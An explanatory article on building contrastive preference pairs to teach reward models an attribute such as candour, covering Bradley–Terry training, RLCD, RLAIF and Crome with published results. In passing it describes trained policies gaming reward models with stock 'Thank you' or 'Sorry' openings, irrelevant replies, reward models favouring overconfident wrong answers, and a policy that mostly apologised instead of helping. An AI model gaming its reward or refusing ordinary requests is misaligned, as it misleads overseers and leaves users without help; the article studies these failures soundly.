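# Building preference pairs that differ in a chosen attribute, to teach a reward model about it

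## Why a reward model needs pairs that differ in the attribute

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models to train language models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, and people cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training. The reward model learns to score responses from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

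Responses have attributes, such as accuracy, length, politeness and candour about uncertainty, each present to some degree. A label gives direct information about an attribute only if the two responses differ in it. In ordinary data, some attributes may hardly ever differ, because both responses often come from the same language model and share its tendencies. If designers want the reward model to respond to such an attribute (the target attribute), they can deliberately make pairs that differ in it, called contrastive pairs.

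### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard way to learn from pairs uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability P that a judge prefers the chosen response:

P = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give P = 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. P depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every P unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Training lowers the loss, −log P, averaged over all the pairs. The loss is near zero for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and large for one that it ranks the wrong way round. *From Approximation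 to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so the choice of pairs determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal representation of the finished response into one number. Then they train the combined model on the preference pairs, usually in a single pass.

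The policy is the language model trained with the reward model's scores. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective subtracts a penalty equal to a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they began. Without this penalty, the policy tends to drift toward text that the reward model scores unreliably. Developers can also skip this training and instead sample several responses from the policy, keeping the one with the highest score.

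Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the best policy under the objective above gives each response its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train the policy directly on the pairs.

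### An attribute that is equal in both responses moves nothing

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of attributes, r = w·f, where f_j measures attribute j and w_j is the weight on it. Write Δ_j for the amount by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in attribute j. The gap in scores is then w·Δ. Differentiating −log P with respect to w_j gives −(1 − P)Δ_j, so one training step of size η changes the weight by

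change in w_j = η × (1 − P) × Δ_j

The factor (1 − P) is the same for every attribute. It is near 0 when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly, 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and near 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair wrongly. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is slightly off in placing the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores, because wrongly ranked pairs get larger ones.) The factor Δ_j determines which weights change. Pairs where Δ_j is zero leave w_j unchanged, whatever their labels and however many of them the dataset contains.

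Suppose people ask a chatbot questions on which the evidence is thin, such as whether some supplement prevents migraines. A response scores 1 for accuracy if it reports the existing trials correctly and 0 if it does not. It scores 1 for candour if it admits how little those trials settle and 0 if it presents the matter as closed. In every pair, one response is accurate and the other is not, but both have the same candour score. Labellers pick the accurate response 88% of the time. Averaged over the data, the update to the accuracy weight w is proportional to 0.88 − σ(w), which reaches zero when w is ln(0.88/0.12), about 2.0. The update to the candour weight is always zero. If that weight starts at 0, it stays there, and the trained model gives the same score to an accurate answer that admits how little the trials settle and to an accurate answer that presents the matter as closed.

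Next we add one contrastive pair, in which both responses are accurate and the candid one is chosen. Their scores are equal, so P = 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The update to the candour weight is η × 0.5 × 1, so with a step size η of 0.1 the weight rises from 0 to 0.05, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.668. The accuracy weight does not change, because the responses are equally accurate. One step is tiny, and the final candour weight depends on how many such pairs there are and how they count in training.

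The two responses within a pair have to differ in candour, and variation across the dataset is not enough. If half of the pairs contained two candid responses and the other half two overconfident ones, Δ for candour would still be zero in every pair. The same holds for DPO if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the same attributes, because the gradient for a pair again contains only the differences between the two responses.

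Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version for linear rewards. Their bound on the error in the learned weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but they measure that error using a matrix built from the differences between paired responses. If those differences are all zero in some direction, the matrix gives no weight to errors in that direction, so the bound does not limit them. They give a two-attribute example in which the responses have the values (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the matrix has a nonzero entry only for the second attribute.

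Poor coverage can damage the policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons the data contain. Their main remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. This makes the policy cautious but teaches the reward model nothing about candour. In a remark on active data collection, they also suggest comparing pairs of responses whose difference is poorly covered by past data, which a contrastive pair does for a single attribute.

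### A real reward model does not start from zero

The example set the initial candour weight to 0, but a real reward model has no separate weight for candour. It begins as a pretrained network whose internal representation already distinguishes candid text from confident text, and the linear layer on top turns that distinction into some difference in score. Training on accuracy pairs also changes parameters that many attributes share, so the model's response to candour can change as a side effect. After training on ordinary pairs, the model therefore has a response to candour that comes partly from pretraining, that nobody chose and that no label corrects.

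In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how well such biases survive preference training. They trained reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data, then used them to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about agency higher (freedom, success), and Gemma-based models ranked words about communion higher (love, friends). When the models were trained on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference substantially, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen kept theirs even at that size. These results come from small models scoring one-word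 answers. Still, the preference data presumably included some pairs that were relevant to those values, and a bias about an attribute with no such pairs would have had even less to correct it.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy on unseen pairs from a helpfulness dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The labels determined how the models ranked pairs like those in the training data, but much of their other behavior depended on random initialization.

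Reward models seem to inherit the wrong preference about candour. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model competent at a task should rank answers, from best to worst: a direct correct answer, a correct answer with stated uncertainty, a wrong answer with stated uncertainty, and a direct wrong answer. All the reward models it tested significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolates the effect more sharply by attaching different confidence scores to otherwise identical responses. The version with the higher confidence score consistently gets the higher reward, whether the response was originally the chosen or the rejected one.

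Pretraining is probably not the only cause of the penalty on hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to the people who label the data, citing studies in which raters disliked expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. So in real datasets, responses sometimes do differ in candour but the labels favour the less candid one, which is a worse problem than the one in the running example.

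The order in *One Bias After Another* also explains why the example targets candour rather than hedging. Hedging should lower the reward slightly when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong, and a single weight cannot do both. Candour, meaning admitting doubt where there is doubt, can sensibly have one positive weight.

If the reward model in the example inherits a candour weight of −1, an accurate, candid response beats an inaccurate, overconfident one with a probability of only 0.73, down from 0.88. The effect on the policy is larger. Between two accurate responses, the formula behind DPO multiplies the odds of the overconfident one by e^(1/β), about 7.4 when β is 0.5. Training on a contrastive pair now has to overcome the negative weight, but the first update is about one and a half times as large as it was from a weight of zero, because the model ranks the pair wrongly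 (P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31).

### What the data must contain

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of changing something, relies on an overlap condition. Loosely, this means that both values of a factor must occur in the data under comparable circumstances. For example, researchers can't measure a drug's effect from a study in which every patient took it.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) extends the idea to reward models, treating the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Applied to literal texts, positivity requires every combination of prompt and two responses to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and no dataset of human language comes close to covering them all. The paper uses "overlap" only for the version that also conditions on characteristics of the user.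 Latent positivity, the version that fits an attribute like candour, reduces texts to underlying factors and requires every combination of factor values, across the prompt and both responses, to have a positive probability. In the running example, latent positivity fails because the combination "one response candid, the other not" has probability zero.

Latent positivity also rules out data in which two attributes always vary together. If the accurate response in each pair is always the candid one too, candour differs in every pair, but only the sum of the two weights affects the loss. When both weights start at zero, each ends at about 1.0, so the model gives an accurate, overconfident response the same score as an inaccurate, candid one.

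Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a milder form of this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in training. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model reached 67.8% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind and 59.7% on pairs where the correlation turned negative. The training correlation explains only part of that drop, because with zero correlation in training, accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5% on the shifted pairs. But accuracy on the shifted pairs fell further with each increase in the training correlation, to 57.8% at 0.9. They class this as a statistical difficulty, which more data could in principle overcome.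 The problem is worse when an attribute never varies, because more of the same data adds nothing.

They acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A linear reward, for instance, doesn't need every combination, as long as the differences between responses separate the attributes. They advise intervening in data collection to control the underlying factors systematically, rather than relying on whatever comparisons turn up.

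### Kinds of contrastive pairs, and four ways to make them

The candour pair in the example was a minimal pair, a contrastive pair in which, ideally, only the target attribute differs. Real pairs usually differ in other attributes too. If the candid response is also longer, then Δ for length is positive, and the update that raises the weight on candour also raises the weight on length. Because of this unintended difference, the reward model may learn to score longer responses higher.

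Tie pairs reduce the weight a reward model gives to spurious attributes, which go with the labels in the data without making a response better. A tie pair consists of two responses that the designer labels equally good, such as a short and a long version of the same candid answer. One way to train on it is to set the target for P at 0.5, which makes the update η × (0.5 − P) × Δ_j. If the model has been rewarding length, P is above 0.5 for the longer response, and the weight on length shrinks towards zero.

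Two of the four main ways to make contrastive pairs are prompting in opposite directions and rewriting. In the first, a designer asks a language model for, say, a candid answer and then an overconfident one, and takes the label from the instruction. The model must be able to produce both versions on request, and the two responses may also differ in other ways. In rewriting, a model edits an existing response to change one attribute, which keeps the two responses more alike. A check must then confirm that the edit changed that attribute and left the rest alone.

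A written principle stating what makes a response better can guide the writing or labelling of the pairs, provided that the model applying it interprets it as the designer meant. The last way is to search for cases that an existing reward model gets wrong. This can reveal flaws that nobody had listed, but it requires a trained reward model and a more trustworthy judge to determine which response is better.

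## Prompting a model in opposite directions

Making contrastive pairs with opposite prompts began with Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (*RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023). Later experiments mostly support prompting for the contrast, but several researchers have replaced RLCD's short, fixed prompts.

### From one prompt to a trained policy

RLCD has six steps:

1. Take a prompt, such as a conversation that ends with a user's question.
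2. Write two versions of it, a positive prompt that calls for the target attribute and a negative prompt that calls for its opposite.
3. Sample one response from a language model with each version.
4. Label the response to the positive prompt "chosen" and the other "rejected", without anyone reading or scoring them.
5. Train a reward model on the pairs.
6. Train the policy with the reward model's scores.

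In the fourth step, each response's label comes from the instruction that produced it. The last two steps are standard.

Yang and colleagues used LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, in versions that had not been trained as assistants. They gave the model a conversation transcript to continue, with its reply starting after the tag "Assistant:". Before the colon, they added a short description in brackets, such as "giving a helpful response" in the positive prompt and "giving an unhelpful response" in the negative one. They used only this pair of phrases for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they drew one of 16 pairs at random for each conversation. To sharpen the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so that in the positive prompt a reply marked helpful follows replies marked unhelpful.

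### Writing the two prompts

The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the target attribute, and the wording of the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. In the notation of the linear example, the first criterion makes Δ large for the target attribute, and the second keeps Δ near zero for everything else.

Yang and colleagues think that working on the second criterion is often more worthwhile. They found that RLCD amplifies small differences between the prompts, so a brief description usually gives enough contrast, while extra wording can introduce unwanted differences. For example, when the harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness, the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of the mentions.

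For candour, a designer could use this pair:

- Positive: (accurate response that states how much the evidence settles)
- Negative: (accurate response that overstates how much the evidence settles)

The two prompts differ in only one word. Both include "accurate" so that the overconfident response does not also get the trials wrong. If the prompts instead contrasted "a careful doctor" with "a pushy salesman", the responses would still differ in candour, but they would also differ in vocabulary, warmth and probably length. The finished training pair consists of the original question, without the bracketed text, and both responses.

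When a question is settled, the model has little to overstate, so the two responses will be about equally candid and the label will be close to random. But if all the questions have thin evidence, the reward model may learn to reward hedging everywhere. A second negative prompt, with "understates" in place of "overstates", would provide examples of needless doubt on settled questions.

### The two methods behind RLCD

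One predecessor is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge, often the same model, picks the better one. In the version Yang and colleagues built for comparison, the label was the probability the judge gave each response of being better. Both responses come from the same distribution, so they are often about equally good, but the judge still has to choose. In one of their examples, a user wants to make a damaging accusation against someone, and both responses help. The judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, which was a stronger preference than it showed on more than half of the pairs.

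The other ancestor is context distillation. A designer adds instructions to the prompt, collects the responses, and fine-tunes a model to give those responses without the instructions. The model then behaves roughly as if the instructions (the context) were still in the prompt. RLCD's positive prompt serves the same purpose as these instructions, but context distillation has no rejected response, so fine-tuning teaches the model to copy each response, including its faults. In a preference pair, faults that both responses share cancel out, so the chosen response only needs to have more of the target attribute than the rejected one.

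RLCD's results seem to come from the contrast between its prompts rather than the wording of the positive prompt alone. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating both RLAIF responses with the positive prompt and letting the judge label them. GPT-4, which they used to compare outputs, still preferred RLCD's policy to the resulting RLAIF policy 81.2% of the time on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness, about the same as against ordinary RLAIF.

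### Easier pairs, more accurate labels

A classifier usually learns most from examples near its decision boundary, which here means pairs whose responses are almost equally good. A judge is also most likely to mislabel these pairs, and mislabelled pairs pull the weight on the target attribute back towards zero. RLCD uses pairs somewhat further from the boundary so that the labels are more accurate.

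Yang and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a simple model. Each response has a true amount of the target attribute, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In RLAIF, both responses come from the same distribution. The judge estimates each amount with an error, also normal with standard deviation 1, and picks the response with the higher estimate. This judge labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of hard pairs, where the true amounts differ by at most 0.2.

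In RLCD, the two prompts have different means. Call the gap between them g. The response to the positive prompt always gets the "chosen" label, and the label is correct with probability

Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

Label accuracy is 50% when g = 0, matches the judge's 75% when g is about 0.95, and reaches 98% when g is 3. Labels on hard pairs can improve too. In a simulation with g = 3, 57.4% of them were correct, because even when two responses differ little in the attribute, the one from the positive prompt more often has slightly more of it. (For a true difference of d, the odds of a correct label are e^(gd) to 1.) But hard pairs become scarce as g grows, falling from 11% of all pairs when the prompts are identical to about 1% when g is 3.

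Real prompts produced a much smaller gap. Yang and colleagues checked their labels against a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA wrote the responses, 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels and 68% of its helpfulness labels agreed with that reward model. The 30-billion-parameter version raised these to 60% and 74%. RLAIF's labels agreed less often in every case, at 44% and 56% for the smaller LLaMA and 46% and 66% for the larger. Even 74% corresponds to a gap of only 0.9 under the formula above, though errors in the checking model make this conversion rough.

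Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, provide separate evidence that machine-labelled pairs near the boundary can make a reward model less accurate. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, had an existing preference model label additional pairs of random samples, and retrained on both. Accuracy on human labels fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. When they instead paired the best and worst of 64 samples, accuracy rose to 72.5%. They suggest that pairs near the boundary may still be useful when humans label them.

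The normal-distribution model has only one attribute, so it accounts for label errors but not unintended differences. In this model, a larger g always improves accuracy, but in practice a stronger prompt may also change tone, length and vocabulary.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on three tasks: responding harmlessly to conversations that often contained offensive text, giving helpful information or advice, and writing story outlines. Each task had about 40,000 prompts for making preference pairs. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated these pairs, but the policy was always LLaMA-7B. For each comparison between methods, human annotators rated 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked the better output in 1,000 pairs. The human scores for the two methods add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. Each cell below gives RLCD's human score, then the share of pairs in which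 GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output.

| RLCD compared with | Generator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF | 7B | 5.62; 84.8% | 5.88; 85.4% | 5.97; 78.5% |
| RLAIF | 30B | 4.71; 60.3% | 4.51; 47.8% | 4.76; 35.9% |
| Context distillation | 7B | 4.51; 69.7% | 5.73; 89.5% | 5.67; 71.8% |
| Context distillation | 30B | 4.80; 64.5% | 5.72; 74.9% | 5.78; 62.2% |

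With the smaller generator, RLCD performs much better than RLAIF. With the larger one, the human annotators rated the two methods almost equally, and GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF's outlines. RLCD's advantage also shrinks when some human labels are available. At 7B, when 20% of the pairs in both training sets were human-labelled, GPT-4's preference for RLCD over RLAIF fell to 68.9% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

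Length may explain part of the helpfulness result. The RLCD policy trained on 7B pairs averaged 118 tokens per helpfulness response, compared with about 35 for each alternative. Longer answers can be more helpful. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the context-distilled policy answers a question about Edison's inventions with "The light bulb." But Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *PopAlign* (2024) that GPT-4 is unreasonably biased towards longer responses. The extra length may come from the pairs. In *RMBoost* (2024), Shen, Xu and colleagues generated RLCD pairs for a question-answering dataset, and the chosen response was generally the longer one.

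The reward models look much weaker than the policies. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 human-labelled examples, on which guessing would score 50%. On harmlessness, RLCD's reward model agreed with the human labels 52.4% of the time at 7B and 55.9% at 30B. The 7B figure is barely distinguishable from chance, since the margin of error is at least two points, and the 30B figure is only modestly better. RLAIF's reward models did worse than guessing, at 35.6% and 45.7%. On helpfulness, RLCD's reward model scored 64.4% to RLAIF's 60.6% at 7B, and 66.7% to 66.2% at 30B.

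RLAIF's harmlessness scores are low partly because the judge's prompt had no worked examples. When Yang and colleagues added the examples from Anthropic's original version of the method, agreement rose to 40.6% at 7B and 57.0% at 30B, slightly above RLCD. But the resulting 30B policy was not very useful, because it often just apologized, said it was unsure how to help and asked for more information.

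Surprisingly, a reward model that agreed with humans on only 52.4% of pairs could train a policy that GPT-4 found less harmful than the original LLaMA 82.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that agreement with humans may not track the quality of the final policy, and that the human labels may contain errors. The human-labelled pairs may also differ in many ways that RLCD's pairs never taught, while the policy could improve through one crude change in behavior. These results are poor evidence that the reward model learned to recognize harmlessness in general.

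### Labels by construction and labels by a judge

RLCD differs from RLAIF in how it generates responses and how it labels them. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues kept the responses from the opposite prompts and had the RLAIF judge relabel them. They trained one policy using the original labels, which were based on the prompt that produced each response, and another using the judge's labels. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the original labels by 86.0 to 14.0 on harmlessness, 86.3 to 13.7 on helpfulness and 88.8 to 11.2 on outlines. LLaMA-7B was evidently much better at writing contrasting responses when prompted than at telling them apart afterwards.

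At 30B, labels by construction won only 54.6 to 45.4 on harmlessness, and lost 47.3 to 52.7 on helpfulness and 36.4 to 63.6 on outlines. The size of the loss on outlines is uncertain because GPT-4 was the only evaluator in this test. In the main experiment at 30B, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines, while the human annotators slightly preferred RLCD's.

Labels by construction can compensate for a weak judge, so they may matter less as models improve, but a capable model is not automatically a reliable judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) found that language models judging without examples fell between 9% and 36% short of Bradley–Terry reward models on tasks like those in the reward models' training data. LLaMA-30B is a very weak judge by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a strong enough judge, designers could bring the two responses closer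 together to make harder pairs. They also suggest using milder prompts with larger models.

Even a perfect judge can't add contrast that the responses lack. Shen and colleagues found that opposite prompts still helped when PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, generated the data. They trained four small reward models on three datasets and measured accuracy on each dataset's own labels. Training on RLCD pairs beat training on RLAIF pairs in all 12 combinations, by about 2 to 11 points. The experiment changed responses and labels together, so it can't show which caused the improvement. The synthetic pairs also didn't replace real data. On UltraFeedback, one reward model reached 79.7% with RLCD pairs alone and 93.0% with the dataset's own pairs.

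Another reason not to let a judge overrule the labels set by the prompts, in the case of candour, is that a language model trained on human preferences may share the raters' bias towards confident text. Asking it which response is better could then reverse correct labels. It would be safer to ask the judge which response claims more than the trials support, and discard the pairs where its answer contradicts the label.

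### How the pairs go wrong

The negative prompt can produce a caricature. When a user asked how to vandalize a mailbox, LLaMA-30B's negative response listed the user's "unethical, immoral, illegal desires" and included the line "I help you do evil". The words come almost directly from the bracketed descriptions. A policy in ordinary use would hardly ever write this, so rejecting it teaches the reward model little about the subtler responses it will have to score. With the smaller model, the label favoured the worse response to the same request. The chosen response offered (nonsensical) instructions, while the rejected one started describing email settings.

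A model trained as a chatbot may also refuse the negative prompt. The rejected response is then a polite refusal, so a harmlessness pair teaches the reward model that refusing is bad. Yang and colleagues largely avoided this by using models without assistant training. Wang and colleagues used a chat model, Yi-34B-Chat, with RLCD-style prompts, and GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in only 75.5% of a sample of pairs. They then trained a smaller chat model on the data. Its win rate against a policy trained by their own method rose from 36.0% to 47.2% on helpfulness but fell from 48.4% to 35.9% on harmlessness. Refused negative prompts could produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not test for them. In the candour example, the equivalent failure is a cautious model adding a caveat to the answer meant to be overconfident.

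The positive prompt can lead the policy to settle on stock phrases, such as the "Thank you" and "Sorry" openings. When Yang and colleagues used prompts about harmlessness alone, the policy frequently gave irrelevant replies, since a meaningless reply rarely harms anyone. Even with the main prompts, refusals became repetitive with the 7B generator. Only 42.5% of the two-word sequences in a sample of the policy's harmlessness outputs were distinct, compared with 74.0% for the original LLaMA. This problem did not appear with the 30B generator.

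These failures leave traces of the prompt in the responses, which a reward model can use to tell which response came from which prompt. *Icon²* (2025) examines this by training models with DPO on pairs generated with opposing system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). After 100 training steps, the model's implied scores ranked 97% of pairs correctly for Qwen2 and 98% for Llama 3. Yet on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, the length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 5.59% to 5.90% for Llama 3 and from 9.95% to 9.75% for Qwen2. The paper attributes this to the models learning superficial marks of the two prompts, such as excess politeness or terseness.

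The near-perfect accuracy does not prove this, because pairs with a large, genuine difference would also be easy to rank. The lack of improvement afterwards is stronger evidence, though the paper was arguing for its own alternative and AlpacaEval 2 doesn't measure honesty or harmlessness specifically. The update rule from the linear example shows how such traces would hinder learning. Suppose every overconfident response opens with "Absolutely!" and the reward model learns to penalize that word until P reaches 0.98. The factor (1 − P) is then 0.02, so each pair moves the candour weight one twenty-fifth as far as it would at equal scores, and the model can fit the data almost perfectly while learning very little about candour.

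### What later methods changed

Wang and colleagues say fixed phrases are weak because they impose the same contrast on every prompt. In their alternative, the model first plans how to write a good or bad answer to the particular question, then writes it. GPT-4 preferred the chosen response in 91.5% of these pairs, against 75.5% with fixed phrases. PairRM, a separate model for ranking responses, preferred it in 85.5%, against 56.5%. The labels are clearly more accurate, but responses written from two separate plans can differ in more unintended ways. For a single attribute such as candour, that could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

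*Icon²* runs a model with opposing prompts to find the direction in which its internal representations change, then adds or subtracts a small amount of that direction while the model responds to the ordinary prompt. Training accuracy rose more slowly, to about 70% after 100 steps and 85% after 600. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate reached 16.07% for Llama 3 and 17.24% for Qwen2. The opposing prompts still define the attribute, so a badly worded pair could produce a direction that mixes candour with tone.

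Pace and colleagues object that RLCD's responses don't come from the policy that the reward model will later score. Their method samples 64 responses from that policy and uses an existing preference model to pick the best and worst. In their experiments, adding these pairs to human data helped more than adding RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues found the reverse, with RLCD slightly ahead in all their comparisons, so the ranking probably depends on the setup. But Pace and colleagues' method has a basic limitation for teaching a missing attribute, because a preference model that ignores candour will not select for it. The best and worst responses will then differ in candour only by chance or through its correlation with something else. If the model has inherited a preference for overconfidence, the new pairs will reinforce that preference.

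## Rewriting a response to change one attribute, and checking the rewrite

Rewriting changes only part of a finished response, so the two texts in a pair share most of their words. RLCD's model instead writes two separate responses, even with closely matched prompts.

An answer to the question about migraines might read, "Two small trials found fewer migraines among people who took the supplement, which suggests that it may help." A designer could ask a language model to make the answer overconfident and change nothing else. The model might change the ending to "which proves that it works." Both versions report the same trials, and their lengths differ by one word, so they are close to a minimal pair.

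The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a response, usually from an existing preference dataset.
2. Instruct a language model to raise or lower one attribute and keep the rest.
3. Label the pair. If the edit raised the target attribute, the rewrite is "chosen". If it lowered the attribute, the original is.
4. Check that the target attribute moved as intended and that nothing else did.
5. If the check fails, ask for a new rewrite or discard the pair.

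The label comes from the instruction, as in RLCD, so a failed edit produces a wrong label unless the check catches it.

### How Crome makes its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, applied this procedure to the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They call the method Crome.

For each question, Crome uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to list five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality or relevance. This saves a designer from writing the list, but limits it to attributes that Gemini generates. Gemini then writes five upgraded versions of the rejected answer, each improving one attribute, and five degraded versions of the chosen answer. Crome pairs each version with the answer it came from. An upgraded version is never paired with the original chosen answer, because one improvement may not be enough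 to make it the better of the two.

Crome makes its tie pairs without writing new text. It takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. In one example, both answers describe the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy from 1621, and the new question is a programmer's question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer is useful, so the correct label is a tie. The answers still differ in length, layout and phrasing, so a reward model that scores one higher must be responding to differences like these.

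In the linear example, this works because relevance and accuracy depend on the question as well as the response. Under the wrong question, both answers score about zero on these two attributes, so Δ for each is about zero, while Δ for length stays the same. The tie update, η × (0.5 − P) × Δ_j, then shrinks the weight on length and barely changes the weight on relevance. It also shrinks the weights on spurious attributes that nobody has identified, provided the two answers differ in them.

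Candour is less clear-cut, because words like "may" and "suggests" stay in an answer whatever question it is paired with. If the reward model recognizes candour only by such words, these ties will counteract the candour pairs. If it compares the strength of a claim with the evidence, the ties will only remove its reward for the hedging words themselves, which is what the designer wants.

### The loss and the filter

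Crome trains on the original pairs, the edited pairs and the tie pairs together. Writing d for the gap between the two scores, the loss is the sum of

- −log σ(d) for each preference pair
- −(λ/2) × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)] for each tie pair

With λ = 1, the setting in all the experiments, the tie term is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by two points. Differentiating it gives the tie update above. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign before λ, which would reward large gaps in tie pairs, but the accompanying explanation describes the opposite.)

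Before filtering, the synthetic pairs outnumber the originals by about 20 to 1. Crome filters them with a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs. It drops a preference pair if the baseline gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 or more, and a tie pair if the baseline's P is between 0.3 and 0.7. After verification and filtering, about one synthetic pair in eight remains. Under the update rule, the filter keeps the pairs that would move the baseline's weights furthest. For ties, those are the pairs where the baseline clearly prefers one response but should prefer neither.

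A good baseline will disagree with a wrong label, so this filter can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from an informative one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits failed, so their labels are wrong. If the filter keeps 45 of those and only 80 of the 950 correct pairs, the share of mislabelled pairs rises from 5% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but the filter would also raise that share in practice, so the edits need a strict check before it is applied.

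### Crome's results

The main test was RewardBench, a collection of response pairs used to measure how often a model ranks the better response first. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain model trained on UltraFeedback and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs made from answers to other questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

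| Model type | Method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
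| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

The headline figure of 87.8 is for the pairwise model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which is better. It doesn't score responses individually, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense. Crome leads RRM by 5.3 points with the pairwise model, but by 2.0 points with the Bradley–Terry model, which does score each response individually.

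Safety and reasoning account for over 90% of the pairwise lead. RRM leads on Chat and Chat-Hard for the Gemma-2-9B Bradley–Terry model and for both types of Qwen2.5-7B model. With Gemma-2-2B, it leads on Chat only. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below the plain model in both settings. So the edited pairs didn't make the model better at ordinary comparisons like those it trained on.

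Extra data doesn't explain the improvement. RRM stayed at about 82.5% with 50% more examples, while Crome still reached about 86% with a third of its data removed. The choice of attributes and the rewriter also matter. Accuracy dropped when the experimenters replaced Gemini's lists with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, and the pairwise average was 85.2% when the weaker Gemma-3-27B generated both the attributes and the edits.

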